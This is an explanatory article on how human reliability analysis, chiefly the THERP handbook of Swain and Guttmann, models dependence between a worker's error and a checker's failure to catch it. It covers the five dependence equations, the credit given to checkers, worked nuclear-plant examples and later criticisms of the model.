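# Dependence between successive human checks in human reliability analysis

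## What does it mean for one human check to depend on another?

Human reliability analysis is a branch of safety engineering that estimates how often people will make errors in work that a hazardous system relies on, such as operating a nuclear power plant. Dependence, one of its central concepts, means that failure at one task changes the probability of failure at another. It matters a great deal when one person is assigned to check another's work, because the protection the check adds depends on how often both people fail on the same occasion.

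Suppose a maintenance worker closes a valve in a power plant's emergency cooling system to service a pump, then forgets to reopen it. Nobody notices during normal operation, because water needs to flow through that pipe only in an emergency. The plant therefore sends a checker, a colleague whose task is to detect errors in completed work, to verify the valve's position. The checker may look closely, see that the valve is shut and report the error. But the checker may also see a signature on the worksheet, assume that a competent colleague finished the job, and only glance at the valve. An analyst estimating how often the valve will stay shut has to decide how much the checker's verdict depends on the valve's actual position and how much on trust in the worker.

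### Error probabilities and independence

The basic measure is the human error probability (HEP), the chance that a person fails at a given task on one occasion. Where records exist, analysts estimate it by dividing the number of errors of a given type by the number of opportunities for that error. Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, puts typical values for skilled actions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

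The standard definitions come from a reference work that two analysts at Sandia Laboratories, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann, wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, treat an error as any action outside the limits that the system can tolerate, with no suggestion of blame. They then separate three probabilities. The basic HEP is the HEP of a task taken alone, unaffected by any other task. The conditional HEP is the HEP of a task given that the preceding task failed. (Strictly, one can also condition on success, but a checker has an error to catch only when the worker has made one.) The joint HEP is the probability that all the human tasks in a set fail together. For the valve,

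joint HEP = (worker's basic HEP) × (checker's conditional HEP).

This equation always holds. Analysts go wrong when they use the checker's basic HEP instead of the conditional one. That substitution is valid only if the two tasks are independent, meaning that the checker is equally likely to fail whether the worker erred or succeeded.

Suppose a worker and a checker, each taken alone, fail 1 time in 100. If their errors are independent, the joint human error probability (HEP) is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If the checker always repeats the worker's error, the checker's conditional HEP is 1 and the joint HEP is 0.01 × 1, or 1 in 100, the same as with no checker. The joint HEP is 100 times higher in the second case, even though each person's individual error rate is the same.

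Swain and Guttmann get the same two numbers from an example with one operator and two neighbouring valves, either of which is enough for the system to work. They assume that an operator who forgets one valve will certainly forget the other. The probability of forgetting both is therefore 0.01, the same as for forgetting one, whereas multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 gives 0.0001. A duplicate valve protects the plant against a mechanical fault in one valve, but not against an operator who thinks of the pair as one item and forgets both.

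Most real cases lie between these extremes, as in another of their examples. A technician calibrates two gauges in succession, with a basic HEP of 0.05 for each. With some intermediate degree of dependence, the probability of failing on the second gauge might be 0.20 after a failure on the first and 0.04 after a success. The technician then fails on both gauges with probability 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, four times the 0.0025 that independence would predict. Yet the overall error rate on the second gauge is still close to 0.05, because the first calibration usually succeeds and the 0.04 then applies. To detect the dependence, a plant would therefore need records that pair the two outcomes on each occasion, rather than separate error logs for each gauge.

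Such records are scarce. Swain and Guttmann note that an analyst may find data on how accurately one person does a job but none on how accurately a colleague checks it. Often the best the analyst can do is use the first person's HEP for the colleague and adjust it, by judgement, for dependence. They regard full independence between a worker and a checker as "most unusual". They also consider it unlikely that a checker would miss every error, but less unlikely than full independence. The HEPs are often uncertain too. Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, acknowledge that most of the handbook's estimates are extrapolated from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, so the adjustment for dependence is usually a judgement applied to a figure that also rests on judgement.

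### Direct influence and common causes

Two people can fail together because one person's failure affects the other, or because the same thing misleads both. Swain and Guttmann call the first direct dependence. It exists when the outcome of one task changes the conditions of the next. For example, an initial failure may make the next task harder, or make the person so anxious that another error becomes more likely. In the valve case, the worker's signature is a direct influence if it leads the checker to believe that the valve is open.

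Common-cause dependence arises when two tasks share an influence, such as high stress, low skill, or an expectation about what one will see, even if there is no contact between the tasks. Shared training, written instructions, and equipment can have the same effect. For example, a technician who sets up a test instrument wrongly will miscalibrate every sensor tested with it, and a colleague who verifies the sensors with the same instrument will find no errors.

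A common cause can make it much more likely that both people fail, even when neither influences the other. Suppose the worker and the checker never speak, and the checker never sees the worksheet. Suppose also that 1 valve in 100 has a misleading label, which gives the worker an even chance of reopening the wrong valve and the checker an even chance of inspecting the wrong one. On the other 99 valves, each person fails only 1 time in 200. Averaged over all the valves, each person's HEP is almost exactly 1 in 100, as before. But on the badly labelled valve both fail 1 time in 4, and that valve alone brings the average joint HEP to about 1 in 400. Assuming independence would give 1 in 10,000, which is too low by a factor of 25.

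This pattern may well be common. Swain and Guttmann hold that most errors in a well-defined workplace, such as a nuclear plant, are caused mainly by the work situation (the labels, the procedures, the layout of the controls), and relatively few by the individual. If they are right, sending a different person into the same situation leaves the main causes of most errors in place.

Those who drew the distinction between direct and common-cause dependence found it "not very useful" for people. They argued that one human error seldom produces another directly, the way a bursting pipe of caustic liquid destroys the pipe beside it. A mistake on one task affects a person's next task mainly through their reaction to knowing, or sensing, that they made it. That state of mind influences performance much as stress or fatigue would. In that sense nearly all human dependence is common-cause dependence,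 so the analyst gains little by classifying cases as one or the other.

In practice, analysts account for shared conditions in two steps. They first adjust each HEP for performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as stress, training and the quality of the written procedures. They then judge how strongly the tasks depend on one another, allowing for any common cause as well as direct influence. The label example shows why the first step alone may not be enough. Analysts can safely multiply the two people's HEPs if they know which valve has the bad label and assign both people an HEP of one half there, but not if they know only the average over all the valves.

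Merging the two kinds of dependence is reasonable for someone who needs a single number, but less helpful for someone who wants to improve a check. Hiding the worksheet from the checker removes a direct influence but does not correct the misleading label, and replacing the label does not stop a checker from trusting signatures. The argument for merging also fits one person doing two tasks better than it fits two people, because an organisation can partly control what information passes between a worker and a checker. Swain and Guttmann say that their chapter on dependence deals primarily with tasks that one person performs.

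### Positive and negative dependence

All the cases so far involve positive dependence, in which failure at one task makes failure at the other more likely. In symbols, for failures A and B,

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B).

Under negative dependence, failure at one task makes failure at the other less likely. Someone who has just made an embarrassing slip takes more care over the next step, while a run of successes can make someone overconfident and lead to an error. Negative dependence can also arise between people. Swain and Guttmann give the example of rivalry at work. A checker who would enjoy catching out a particular colleague might look harder for that colleague's mistakes. A direct influence can also reduce errors, as when a mistake sets off an alarm and the operator becomes more careful.

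The handbook's model nevertheless covers only positive dependence. The handbook says that people in nuclear plants usually cooperate and that negative dependence is relatively rare, but it gives no data for this. The omission is fairly harmless. If a checker becomes more alert after a colleague's mistake, an analyst who assumes independence will overstate the joint HEP and make the plant look somewhat more dangerous than it is, whereas overlooking positive dependence makes the plant look safer than it is. The handbook's reasoning may not apply in other settings, because negative dependence may be less rare where an organisation deliberately rewards checkers for finding faults.

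### Where the idea came from

In the early 1950s, Sandia began estimating how human error affected the reliability of the American nuclear weapons it worked on. In November 1962 Swain chaired a symposium on the subject at the annual meeting of the Human Factors Society, and Swain, Altman and Rook (1963) published the papers as *Human Error Quantification*. There Swain introduced the name THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction) for the method he and his colleague L. W. Rook had developed. Boring describes it as the first formal method of human reliability analysis.

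Dependence between checks was a problem in human reliability analysis almost from the start. In *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis*, Swain (1963) works through an invented case in which a radio operator reads a five-digit code aloud, twice, to a pilot. Swain estimates the error rate at 0.002 and does not lower it for the repetition, because the operator will probably look at the number only once and, on a second look, would tend to "see" the wrong number already spoken.

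Swain then adds a second operator to monitor the first. He does not square 0.002, which would give 0.000004, because a monitor, consciously or not, assumes that the other person has done the work correctly. Instead, he gives the monitor a 0.15 probability of missing an error, which makes the joint HEP 0.0003, 75 times the figure from squaring. The 0.15 is a rough estimate. It is an average from studies of inspectors, mostly watching for infrequent defects in industrial assembly work, and was not measured on radio operators listening to each other. Swain also writes that THERP itself makes no assumption about dependence, and that an analyst may treat tasks as independent, even knowing that they are not, if the result is accurate enough for the purpose.

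The method reached nuclear power through the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400). *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009) describes this study as the first large-scale use of probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts using this approach trace the chains of equipment failures and human errors that could lead from an initial fault to an accident, and combine their probabilities to estimate how likely each outcome is. The calculations include HEPs alongside the failure probabilities of pumps and valves, so a joint HEP that is 100 times too low makes any accident that requires both errors seem 100 times rarer than it is.

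WASH-1400 includes a human error much like the valve case. An operator might forget to reopen a motor-driven valve after a monthly flush of the emergency injection lines, and an inspector might then skip the inspection or fail to notice the switch's position. The analysts multiplied the operator's HEP by a single probability for the inspector, which they had already raised to allow for dependence between the two. The study called this dependence "coupling". Swain and Guttmann later described the result as a gross estimate that was adequate for its purpose.

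WASH-1400 also contained a first general rule for cases between independence and complete dependence. For moderate dependence, analysts took the geometric mean of the joint HEPs under those two extremes. With two basic HEPs of 0.01, the result is the square root of 0.0001 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. For high dependence, they took the geometric mean of the moderate and complete values, which gives about 1 in 300. These results are convenient points on a logarithmic scale, but the rule has no evident connection to the checker's mental processes.

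Geometric means were still in use when *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1978) reported that the new handbook was about half complete and listed four levels of dependence. Swain and Guttmann had dropped the geometric means by the draft of October 1980 because they wanted a model that was easier to understand in practical terms and gave somewhat higher failure estimates. They added a low level between zero and moderate, for a total of five, and wrote a new equation for each level.

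## How does the THERP handbook turn dependence into probabilities?

An analyst using the handbook's model takes a task's basic HEP and judges which of five dependence levels applies between that task and the one before it. The equation for that level then gives the conditional HEP.

Swain and Guttmann explain their reasoning about dependence and give worked examples in Chapter 7 of the handbook's October 1980 draft. The final edition, published in 1983, covers dependence in Chapter 10. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces the final edition's failure equations, numbered 10-14 to 10-18. These equations match the draft's worked figures.

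### The five equations

In the table below, k is the basic HEP of the second task. The last two columns show the results of the equations for two tasks that each have a basic HEP of 0.01, like those of the worker and the checker in the valve example.

| Dependence level | Conditional HEP | Dependence weight (d) | Conditional HEP if k = 0.01 | Joint HEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
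| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 1/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 1/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 1/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

All five are versions of one formula, which Yang and Park write with percentages:

conditional HEP = d + (1 − d)k.

The dependence weight d measures how far the conditional HEP lies from the basic HEP (d = 0) toward certain failure (d = 1). At low dependence, for example, the conditional HEP lies one-twentieth of the way from the basic HEP to 1. For basic HEPs of 0.01 or less, Swain and Guttmann suggest using conditional HEPs of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5 for low, moderate and high dependence instead of calculating them.

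Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US nuclear regulator, tell the analyst to start with a nominal human error probability (HEP) from the handbook's tables. The analyst multiplies it by a factor for stress, type of task and experience to get the basic HEP, then uses the dependence equation to adjust the result.

The draft's main worked example has three tasks in a row, with basic HEPs of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005. The analyst judges that dependence is low between the first two tasks and high between the second and third. The conditional HEPs are then

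- second task: (1 + 19 × 0.003)/20 = 0.05285
- third task: (1 + 0.005)/2 = 0.5025.

The joint HEP is 0.001 × 0.05285 × 0.5025, or about 2.7 in 100,000. Multiplying the three basic HEPs instead gives 1.5 in 100 million, nearly 1,800 times lower. Swain and Guttmann call the lower figure "an unbelievably low error probability for most human activities".

In this example, the calculation treats the third task as dependent only on the second and ignores any lingering effect of the first. Swain and Guttmann concede that this is "not entirely valid", but argue that the immediately preceding task usually matters most and that basic HEPs are too uncertain to justify a finer calculation.

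The shortcut underestimates the chance of failure when one hidden cause affects every task. In the earlier plant example, 1 valve in 100 has a misleading label that gives each person an even chance of going to the wrong valve. Once the worker has failed, the checker fails about 1 time in 4, because the worker's failure makes a bad label more likely. Once both have failed, the valve almost certainly has a bad label, and a third person fails about 1 time in 2. An analyst who assigned the third person the same conditional HEP as the second would estimate 1 in 4.

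### How much a second task can reduce the risk

The conditional HEP equals d + (1 − d)k, so it can never be lower than d. Even if the second person never errs when working alone (k = 0), the joint HEP is still d times the first person's HEP. The second task can therefore reduce the risk by a factor of at most 20 at low dependence, 7 at moderate dependence and 2 at high dependence, and it provides no reduction at complete dependence.

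Because of these limits, improving the second person achieves little when the two people are dependent. Suppose a plant replaces a checker whose basic HEP is 0.01 with one whose basic HEP is 0.00001. The joint HEP falls 1,000-fold under independence, but only 16% at low dependence, 6% at moderate dependence and 1% at high dependence. Making the first person ten times more reliable cuts the joint HEP tenfold at every level. Reducing the dependence between two people with basic HEPs of 0.01 from high to low cuts it about eightfold.

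The limits come from the handbook's formula, and probability theory does not require them. R. G. Easterling, of Sandia's statistics division, proposed an alternative in an appendix to the draft chapter. The analyst lists the conditions under which the two tasks might take place, estimates the joint HEP under each, and averages the results, weighted by how common each condition is. The calculation for the misleading label works this way. To allow for direct influence as well, Easterling suggested multiplying the odds of the second failure by some factor.

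With a factor of 100, which Easterling offered as an example of fairly strong dependence, a basic HEP of 0.01 becomes a conditional HEP of about 0.5, just as at high dependence in the main model. But a basic HEP of 0.001 becomes 0.09, and one of 0.0001 becomes 0.01. Easterling's approach therefore gives a better checker much more credit than the main model does. The two approaches differ on an empirical question, whether people who are very reliable alone remain more reliable than others after a colleague's mistake, and the draft has no data that would settle it.

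### A person who sometimes copies

The draft also has equations for success after success, and they use the same weights. If the second task has a basic HEP of B, the two sets of equations together give

P(second fails, if the first failed) = d + (1 − d)B

P(second fails, if the first succeeded) = (1 − d)B.

These are exactly the probabilities for a person who copies the first outcome, right or wrong, with probability d, and otherwise works independently. At high dependence, it is as if the checker accepts whatever the worker did on a random half of jobs, and on the rest inspects the valve as though no one had touched it. Swain and Guttmann did not derive the equations this way, and real checkers presumably behave less neatly, perhaps looking at everything with a little too much trust. But the copying description makes it easier to see what a given level of dependence implies about a person's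 behavior.

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves the weight, d, so the weight is the difference between the failure rate after a failure and the failure rate after a success. In the earlier example of a technician calibrating two gauges, those rates were 0.20 and 0.04, and their difference, 0.16, is slightly above the weight for moderate dependence.

Now let A be the first person's HEP. Averaged over the first person's failures and successes, the second person's overall HEP is

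A[d + (1 − d)B] + (1 − A)(1 − d)B = dA + (1 − d)B.

This is a weighted average of the two people's HEPs, and when d is above zero it equals B only if A equals B. If a worker fails 5 times in 100 and a more careful checker, working alone, would fail once in 100, high dependence raises the checker's overall HEP to 3 in 100. If the two people switch roles, the less careful one's HEP falls from 5 in 100 to 3 in 100 through copying a better colleague.

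When two people's performance is dependent, their errors tend to fall on the same occasions. This raises risk when one person checks another, because only one of them needs to succeed, but lowers it when a job fails unless both succeed. With basic HEPs of 0.01, the chance that at least one of two people fails is about 0.020 under independence and 0.015 at high dependence.

Swain and Guttmann illustrate both effects with three manual valves that workers must reopen after maintenance. Water has to pass through either of two parallel valves and then through a third. When the basic HEP for each valve is 0.01, moving from zero to high dependence raises the probability of system failure from 0.011 to 0.014. When the HEP for the third valve is 0.05, the same change lowers the probability from 0.051 to 0.038. (The 0.038 would be nearer 0.033 without the rounding in the draft's tables.) They conclude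 that an analyst has no convenient way to tell in advance whether dependence will matter, and has to calculate its effect case by case.

In the model, the joint HEP also depends on which person goes first. In another of the draft's examples, two tasks with basic HEPs of 0.01 and 0.001 are highly dependent. The joint HEP is 0.005 if the less reliable task comes first and 0.0005 if it comes second. This difference is reasonable if the second person copies the first, since it is better to copy someone who is usually right. It makes no sense if the dependence comes from a misleading label, because the label affects two people who never communicate the same way whoever goes first. Swain and Guttmann held that nearly all human dependence comes from common causes. If so, the order should seldom matter much, but their equations fit direct influence better.

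### Do the equations obey the laws of probability?

Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, argue that the equations conflict with Bayes' law. Bayes' law implies that the probability of two events occurring together is the same whichever event the calculation starts from. Applying the handbook's formula in both directions gives

A × [d + (1 − d)B] = B × [d + (1 − d)A].

This simplifies to dA = dB. Unless the tasks are independent, it is therefore true only when the two HEPs are equal.

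Herberger and Boring's second objection is that complete dependence can produce impossible probabilities. Suppose one event has a probability of 0.7 and another a probability of 0.04. They cannot occur together more often than the rarer one occurs, so their joint probability is at most 0.04. The conditional probability of the rarer event, given the other, is at most 0.04/0.7, or 0.057. Complete dependence sets that conditional probability to 1 and the joint probability to 0.7, both above these limits. Herberger and Boring muddle the argument somewhat by comparing joint probabilities from THERP with conditional probabilities from Bayes' law, but comparing probabilities of the same kind leads to the same conclusion.

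Both objections assume that A and B are the overall probabilities of the two events. Swain and Guttmann instead define the basic HEP as the HEP of a task taken alone. Under their definition, the second event in the example would have a probability of 0.04 in isolation and 0.7 when it completely depends on the first, which breaks no law of probability. The copying description shows that the model is coherent, because a person could behave that way and produce exactly these probabilities. The equations also apply only from an earlier task to a later one, so an analyst has no reason to use them in reverse with the same weight.

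The criticism matters for analysts who take HEPs from operating records. A checker's error rate in those records is the overall HEP, which already includes the colleague's influence. An analyst who uses that figure as k counts part of the influence twice, and may calculate a joint HEP higher than the checker's recorded error rate, which is impossible. The mistake is small when the two people are about equally reliable. Swain and Guttmann say that the basic HEPs in a dependence problem are usually equal or within a factor of three of each other. Herberger and Boring expect more trouble when analysts feed large amounts of data into these models or run them as simulations.

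They propose instead a scale that runs from independence to the highest conditional probability that the two overall probabilities allow. High, intermediate and low dependence lie one-half, one-quarter and one-eighth of the way up. This scheme cannot produce an impossible result, but they offer no data for their fractions either.

### How Swain and Guttmann chose the weights

In developing the handbook, Swain and Guttmann first wrote down what they believed about human performance, from experience and whatever data they had, and then looked for simple mathematics that fit those beliefs. They describe the mathematical expressions as secondary to sound psychology. For dependence, they looked for weights that would lead to "believable answers" in nuclear plant work. They tried several schemes, which give the following joint HEPs for two tasks with basic HEPs of 0.01.

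| Scheme | Zero | Low | Moderate | High | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric means (WASH-1400) | 0.0001 | none | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Logarithmic scale | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Four equal steps | 0.0001 | 0.0026 | 0.005 | 0.0075 | 0.01 |
| Adopted weights | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.0015 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

The logarithmic scale adds a low level to the old geometric-mean rule, so the first two rows agree wherever both have a value. It spaces the exponents evenly between that of the basic HEP and zero. For a basic HEP of 0.01, or 10⁻², the conditional HEPs for low, moderate and high dependence have exponents of −1.5, −1 and −0.5.

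Swain and Guttmann dropped this scale because they considered its results unrealistically low whenever the basic HEPs were low. For two tasks that each had a basic HEP of 0.003, their general-purpose figure for a single error, low dependence gave a joint HEP of only 0.00004. They thought analysts using such numbers would often underestimate the influence of human error.

Four equal steps between the basic HEP and 1 had the opposite fault. Low dependence gave a conditional HEP of about 0.25, so an analyst who changed a judgement from "none" to "a little" would raise the joint HEP about 25-fold in the example above. Swain and Guttmann thought this jump was much too large. They settled on roughly 5%, 15% and 50% of the distance from the basic HEP to 1 for low, moderate and high dependence. (The equation for moderate dependence uses 1/7, or 14.3%.) They set no level between high and complete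 dependence because moving from high dependence to any such level would less than double the joint HEP.

The adopted weights only partly remove the problem that ruled out the equal steps. With basic HEPs of 0.01, the joint HEP rises sixfold between zero and low dependence. With basic HEPs of 0.001, it rises 51-fold, from 1 in a million to 51 in a million. Swain and Guttmann saw this widening gap as an advantage, since they trusted the lowest HEPs least, and the product of two such HEPs is even less trustworthy. But for reliable people, the decision between zero and low dependence therefore affects the joint HEP far more than any choice among the higher levels.

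None of these arguments rests on measurements of how often people fail together. The authors acknowledge that they judged each scheme by whether its results seemed plausible to them. In the draft, they call the weights "interim values", say that work on dependence is continuing, and doubt that anyone will ever fully solve the problem. Yang and Park, who have begun to re-estimate the weights from simulator experiments, report that analysts have used the originals unchanged for more than four decades.

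### Choosing a level

Swain and Guttmann intend the equations for cases without good data. They tell analysts to use measured conditional HEPs if available, and to estimate a conditional HEP directly if they trust that estimate more than the model. Otherwise the analyst has to pick a level of dependence. Swain and Guttmann say that zero and complete dependence are relatively easy to recognise, but that there are no set rules for telling low, moderate and high dependence apart.

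The THERP handbook gives guidelines for judging the level of dependence between two tasks. Dependence increases as the tasks come closer together in time and space, so operating two adjacent switches at about the same time involves more dependence than operating two at opposite ends of the control room. It also increases when the tasks serve related functions, for example within one subsystem. When different people do the tasks, dependence increases with their similarity in status, training, responsibility, and various social and psychological factors. The level can change from one pair of tasks to the next, so the analyst should judge each pair separately.

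An analyst who hesitates between two levels of dependence should take the higher one. This is cautious for a check, where one success is enough, but the draft acknowledges that it makes the estimate more optimistic for a job in which every step has to succeed.

A very low joint HEP is a reason to reconsider the level of dependence. Two errors with basic HEPs of 0.003 would coincide 9 times in a million if they were independent, and Swain and Guttmann find even that too low to believe for most human actions. Later guidance suggested a minimum of about 1 in 100,000. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) reports that analysts have often read this minimum as an absolute floor, even though it may have been intended only as a prompt to check.

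The guideline about related functions is the hardest to apply because it depends on how the operator sees the equipment. Some control rooms have paired switches for two valves, and operators habitually turn both at once, one with each hand. Dependence is then complete for errors of omission (leaving out an action), as with the two neighbouring valves described earlier. Errors of commission (doing an action wrongly) need a separate judgement. An operator who turns one switch the wrong way will probably do the same with the other if both turn clockwise to open the valves, but this is less likely if the switches are mirror images.

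A group of valves that the written procedure covers in a single step also normally counts as one item, unless some should be open and others closed, which breaks up the pattern. Swain and Guttmann regret that they cannot give detailed rules for judging such cases.

Sometimes none of the handbook's levels of dependence fits. In one example, a technician sets up test equipment and uses it to calibrate three instruments. The probability of a faulty set-up is 0.01, and a faulty set-up makes all three instruments look as if they need adjusting. The analysts judged that the technician would adjust the first without suspicion, but would become suspicious at the second 9 times in 10 and discover the fault. A technician who was not suspicious by then would adjust the third as well. The probability of miscalibrating all three is therefore 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

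Swain and Guttmann then refine the estimate by supposing that half of the faulty set-ups cause large errors, which are much easier to notice. This lowers the probability to about 1 in 2,000. The 0.1 lies between the low and moderate levels of dependence. They chose it by direct judgement because the model cannot represent a person who grows suspicious as evidence builds up.

The THERP handbook uses an income tax example to show how the levels of dependence differ. Suppose a client gives a tax firm expense records that are wrong but believable. The firm cannot detect the error, so its work is completely dependent on the client's. If the client and the firm separately prepare returns from the same records, their mistakes in arithmetic and in interpreting the rules can count as independent.

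Suppose instead that the taxpayer works alone and checks the return immediately. Adding each column from top to bottom again means high dependence, and by the equations the check catches about half the errors. Adding from bottom to top means low dependence, and the check catches roughly 19 errors in 20. Some dependence remains because a badly written 3 that was misread as an 8 the first time may be misread again. If the taxpayer waits a day and redoes the sums without looking at the earlier work, the new arithmetic is essentially independent of the old. But a taxpayer who misread an ambiguous instruction on the form will probably misread it the same way the next day, so dependence for that kind of error is still high or complete.

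The same second look can therefore be nearly useless against one kind of error and very effective against another, so an analyst who assigns one level of dependence to the whole check will misjudge how well it catches at least one of them. The example also shows that analysts can overestimate independence. Swain and Guttmann assume that the client and the firm interpret the rules independently, but an instruction ambiguous enough to mislead one person twice could well mislead two people.

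## How much credit does the handbook give to a person who checks another's work?

For most routine checks, the THERP handbook assumes that a second person catches nine errors in ten. Swain and Guttmann give this figure, and others for different kinds of check, in a chapter on "human redundancy", their term for having people check work during or after a task. A check is one kind of recovery factor, which *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (Boring and Gertman, 2016) defines as anything in a plant that keeps a fault or error from having unwanted effects. The credit for a check is the amount by which it lowers the estimated probability that an error stays uncorrected, so a checker who misses 1 error in 10 lowers that probability tenfold.

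Swain and Guttmann give little or no credit to people who check their own work. They tell the analyst to judge each such case separately, using the levels of dependence. The values below apply when one person checks another's work.

### Values for different kinds of check

These figures come from the 1980 draft. The final edition of 1983 has a corresponding table.

| Kind of check | Probability of missing an error | Uncertainty range |
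|---|---|---|
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Routine check without written material | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.9 |
| Special one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Hands-on check, such as taking a separate measurement | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.5 |
| Second checker on a routine task | 0.5 | none given |
| Third or later checker on a routine task | 1 (no credit) | none given |
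| Team member who reads out the steps and also checks | 0.5 | none given |

The upper limit of 0.5 for hands-on checks may be a misprint for 0.05. The draft has separate values for checking valve positions and for inspectors who walk around the plant looking for anything abnormal.

Swain and Guttmann started from the 0.10 for a routine check, which the WASH-1400 analysts had already used. They doubled it for checks without written material, because a checker without a list is especially likely to overlook something. They halved it for one-off checks, because they expected a colleague who is asked to look at something outside the normal routine to be more alert. For hands-on checks, they assumed that the checker performs about as well as the person who did the work.

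All the values apply when the check takes place and the checker can see the error directly, without having to interpret anything.

### Why checkers miss visible errors

Swain and Guttmann argue that trust in a reliable colleague affects what the checker perceives, so the checker often fails to "see" an error in plain view. If the colleague is a novice, the checker can take extra care and be more likely to notice errors. They say that an analyst cannot predict this extra care in the abstract, but may use the 0.05 value where there is evidence of it.

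They also describe a check at an assembly plant that was not carried out as written. The procedure told an assembler to call an inspector before tightening a part to a specified torque. The inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque in a separate set of procedures, then watch the meter on the wrench. Instead, the inspector asked the assembler what the torque should be. The assembler answered, then tightened the part while looking at the inspector rather than the meter, and after a while the inspector said it was fine.

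This was a primed check, meaning the checker learned the first person's answer before forming their own. If the assembler had the wrong torque in mind, the inspector would then have the same wrong torque in mind. Swain and Guttmann calculate that an analyst who gave this inspection the usual 90% credit would underestimate the joint human error probability (HEP) by a factor of ten.

They therefore want analysts to estimate how many people carry out a procedure properly. The estimate matters because even a minority of empty checks removes most of the credit. If one inspection in five catches nothing, like the one above, and the rest miss 1 error in 10, the average probability of a miss is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.28. The check then lowers the risk by a factor of less than four, instead of ten.

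The draft gives rough estimates of how often people follow such rules. Someone responsible for starting a check forgets to do so 1 time in 1,000. But people fail half the time to use a checklist properly, which means ticking off each step before starting the next, and several reviewers of the draft thought this estimate was too optimistic. At several plants the authors saw workers complete a number of steps and then tick them all off together. If misusing a checklist is as bad as not having one, the average checker in such a plant misses about 15% of errors rather than 10%.

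Some managers worry that people work less carefully when they know that someone will check their work. Swain and Guttmann call this a misconception, or at least a very rare problem, because the worker would have to become careless enough to cancel the check's benefit. If the checker misses 1 error in 10, the worker's HEP would have to rise tenfold. They knew of no such case in the kind of work they studied. Their argument is weaker for checks that receive less credit. If the checker misses half of all errors, the worker's HEP only has to double to cancel the benefit.

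### Second and third checkers

Swain and Guttmann expected a second or third checker to be less effective than the first, because by then nobody expects to find anything wrong and checkers may regard the assignment as "make-work". Swain and Guttmann therefore assign high dependence between successive checkers, which gives the second a 0.5 probability of missing an error that the first missed. They give no credit for a third checker on a routine task.

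If a worker's HEP is 0.01, one routine check lowers the joint HEP to 0.001 and a second lowers it to 0.0005. Additional checkers do not lower it further.

The same 0.5 applies when one member of a two-person team reads out the instructions and the other carries them out, as often happens in calibration work. The person reading is also supposed to notice mistakes, but Swain and Guttmann consider this a passive role and assign high dependence.

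Other analysts give the checker more credit. In a practice exercise in Boring and Gertman's course, a control room supervisor reads the procedure while an operator performs the actions, and the exercise assumes only moderate dependence between them. The supervisor's different rank and duties may justify this, but assuming moderate rather than high dependence cuts the conditional HEP roughly threefold, from about 0.5 to about 0.15.

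SPAR-H, a simplified method derived from THERP, also allows more credit for repeated checks. The worksheets that Kelly and Boring reproduce require at least moderate dependence for the third error in a series and at least high dependence for the fourth. If the worker's error counts as the first, these minimums apply to the second and third checkers. Suppose the first checker's 0.10 stays the same and the two later checkers would also miss 1 error in 10 working alone. The minimum levels then give a joint HEP of about 0.00013 for a worker and three checkers, about a quarter of the handbook's 0.0005.

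### Counting dependence twice, or too little

The 0.10 and 0.20 values are better understood as conditional HEPs than as basic ones. Swain and Guttmann explain in the same passage that the checker's trust in the worker makes errors harder to notice, and the values already seem to allow for that trust. Adjusting them for dependence on the worker would therefore usually be a mistake. The draft does not state this as a rule, so an analyst who looks up the 0.10 value could easily take it for a basic HEP and make the adjustment.

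The WASH-1400 case described earlier, in which an inspector may miss a valve that an operator forgot to reopen, shows the effect. The analysts credited the inspection with cutting the chance that the valve stays closed about tenfold, which already allowed for dependence. The table below assumes that the operator forgets 1 time in 100.

| Treatment of the inspector | Probability that the inspector misses the error | Joint HEP |
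|---|---|---|
| As reliable as the operator, and independent | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Checker value used as it stands | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Checker value raised again for moderate dependence | 0.23 | 0.0023 |
| Checker value raised again for high dependence | 0.55 | 0.0055 |

In the last row, the analyst has counted the inspector's trust twice and given the inspection credit for less than a twofold reduction.

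If the checker's basic HEP is 0.01, a conditional HEP of 0.10 implies a dependence weight of 0.09, between low and moderate dependence, and one of 0.20 implies a weight of 0.19, between moderate and high. The 0.01 for hands-on checks implies a weight of zero, so it includes no allowance for dependence. It suits a checker who takes a fresh measurement with a different instrument, but not one who borrows the worker's instrument.

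The opposite mistake is to treat 0.10 as independent of everything else. An analyst who gives three successive checkers 0.10 each, after a worker with an HEP of 0.01, gets a joint HEP of 1 in 100,000. The handbook's rules give 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times higher. The 0.10 allows for the first checker's trust in the worker but not for the second checker's trust in the first.

The handbook's values may also miss some common causes of error. They are meant for errors that are directly visible, so they do not cover a misleading label that sends both people to the wrong valve. In the earlier label example, the checker failed about 1 time in 4 after the worker failed, even though neither trusted the other. An analyst who knows of such a hazard has to model it separately, because using the 0.10 value would give the check too much credit.

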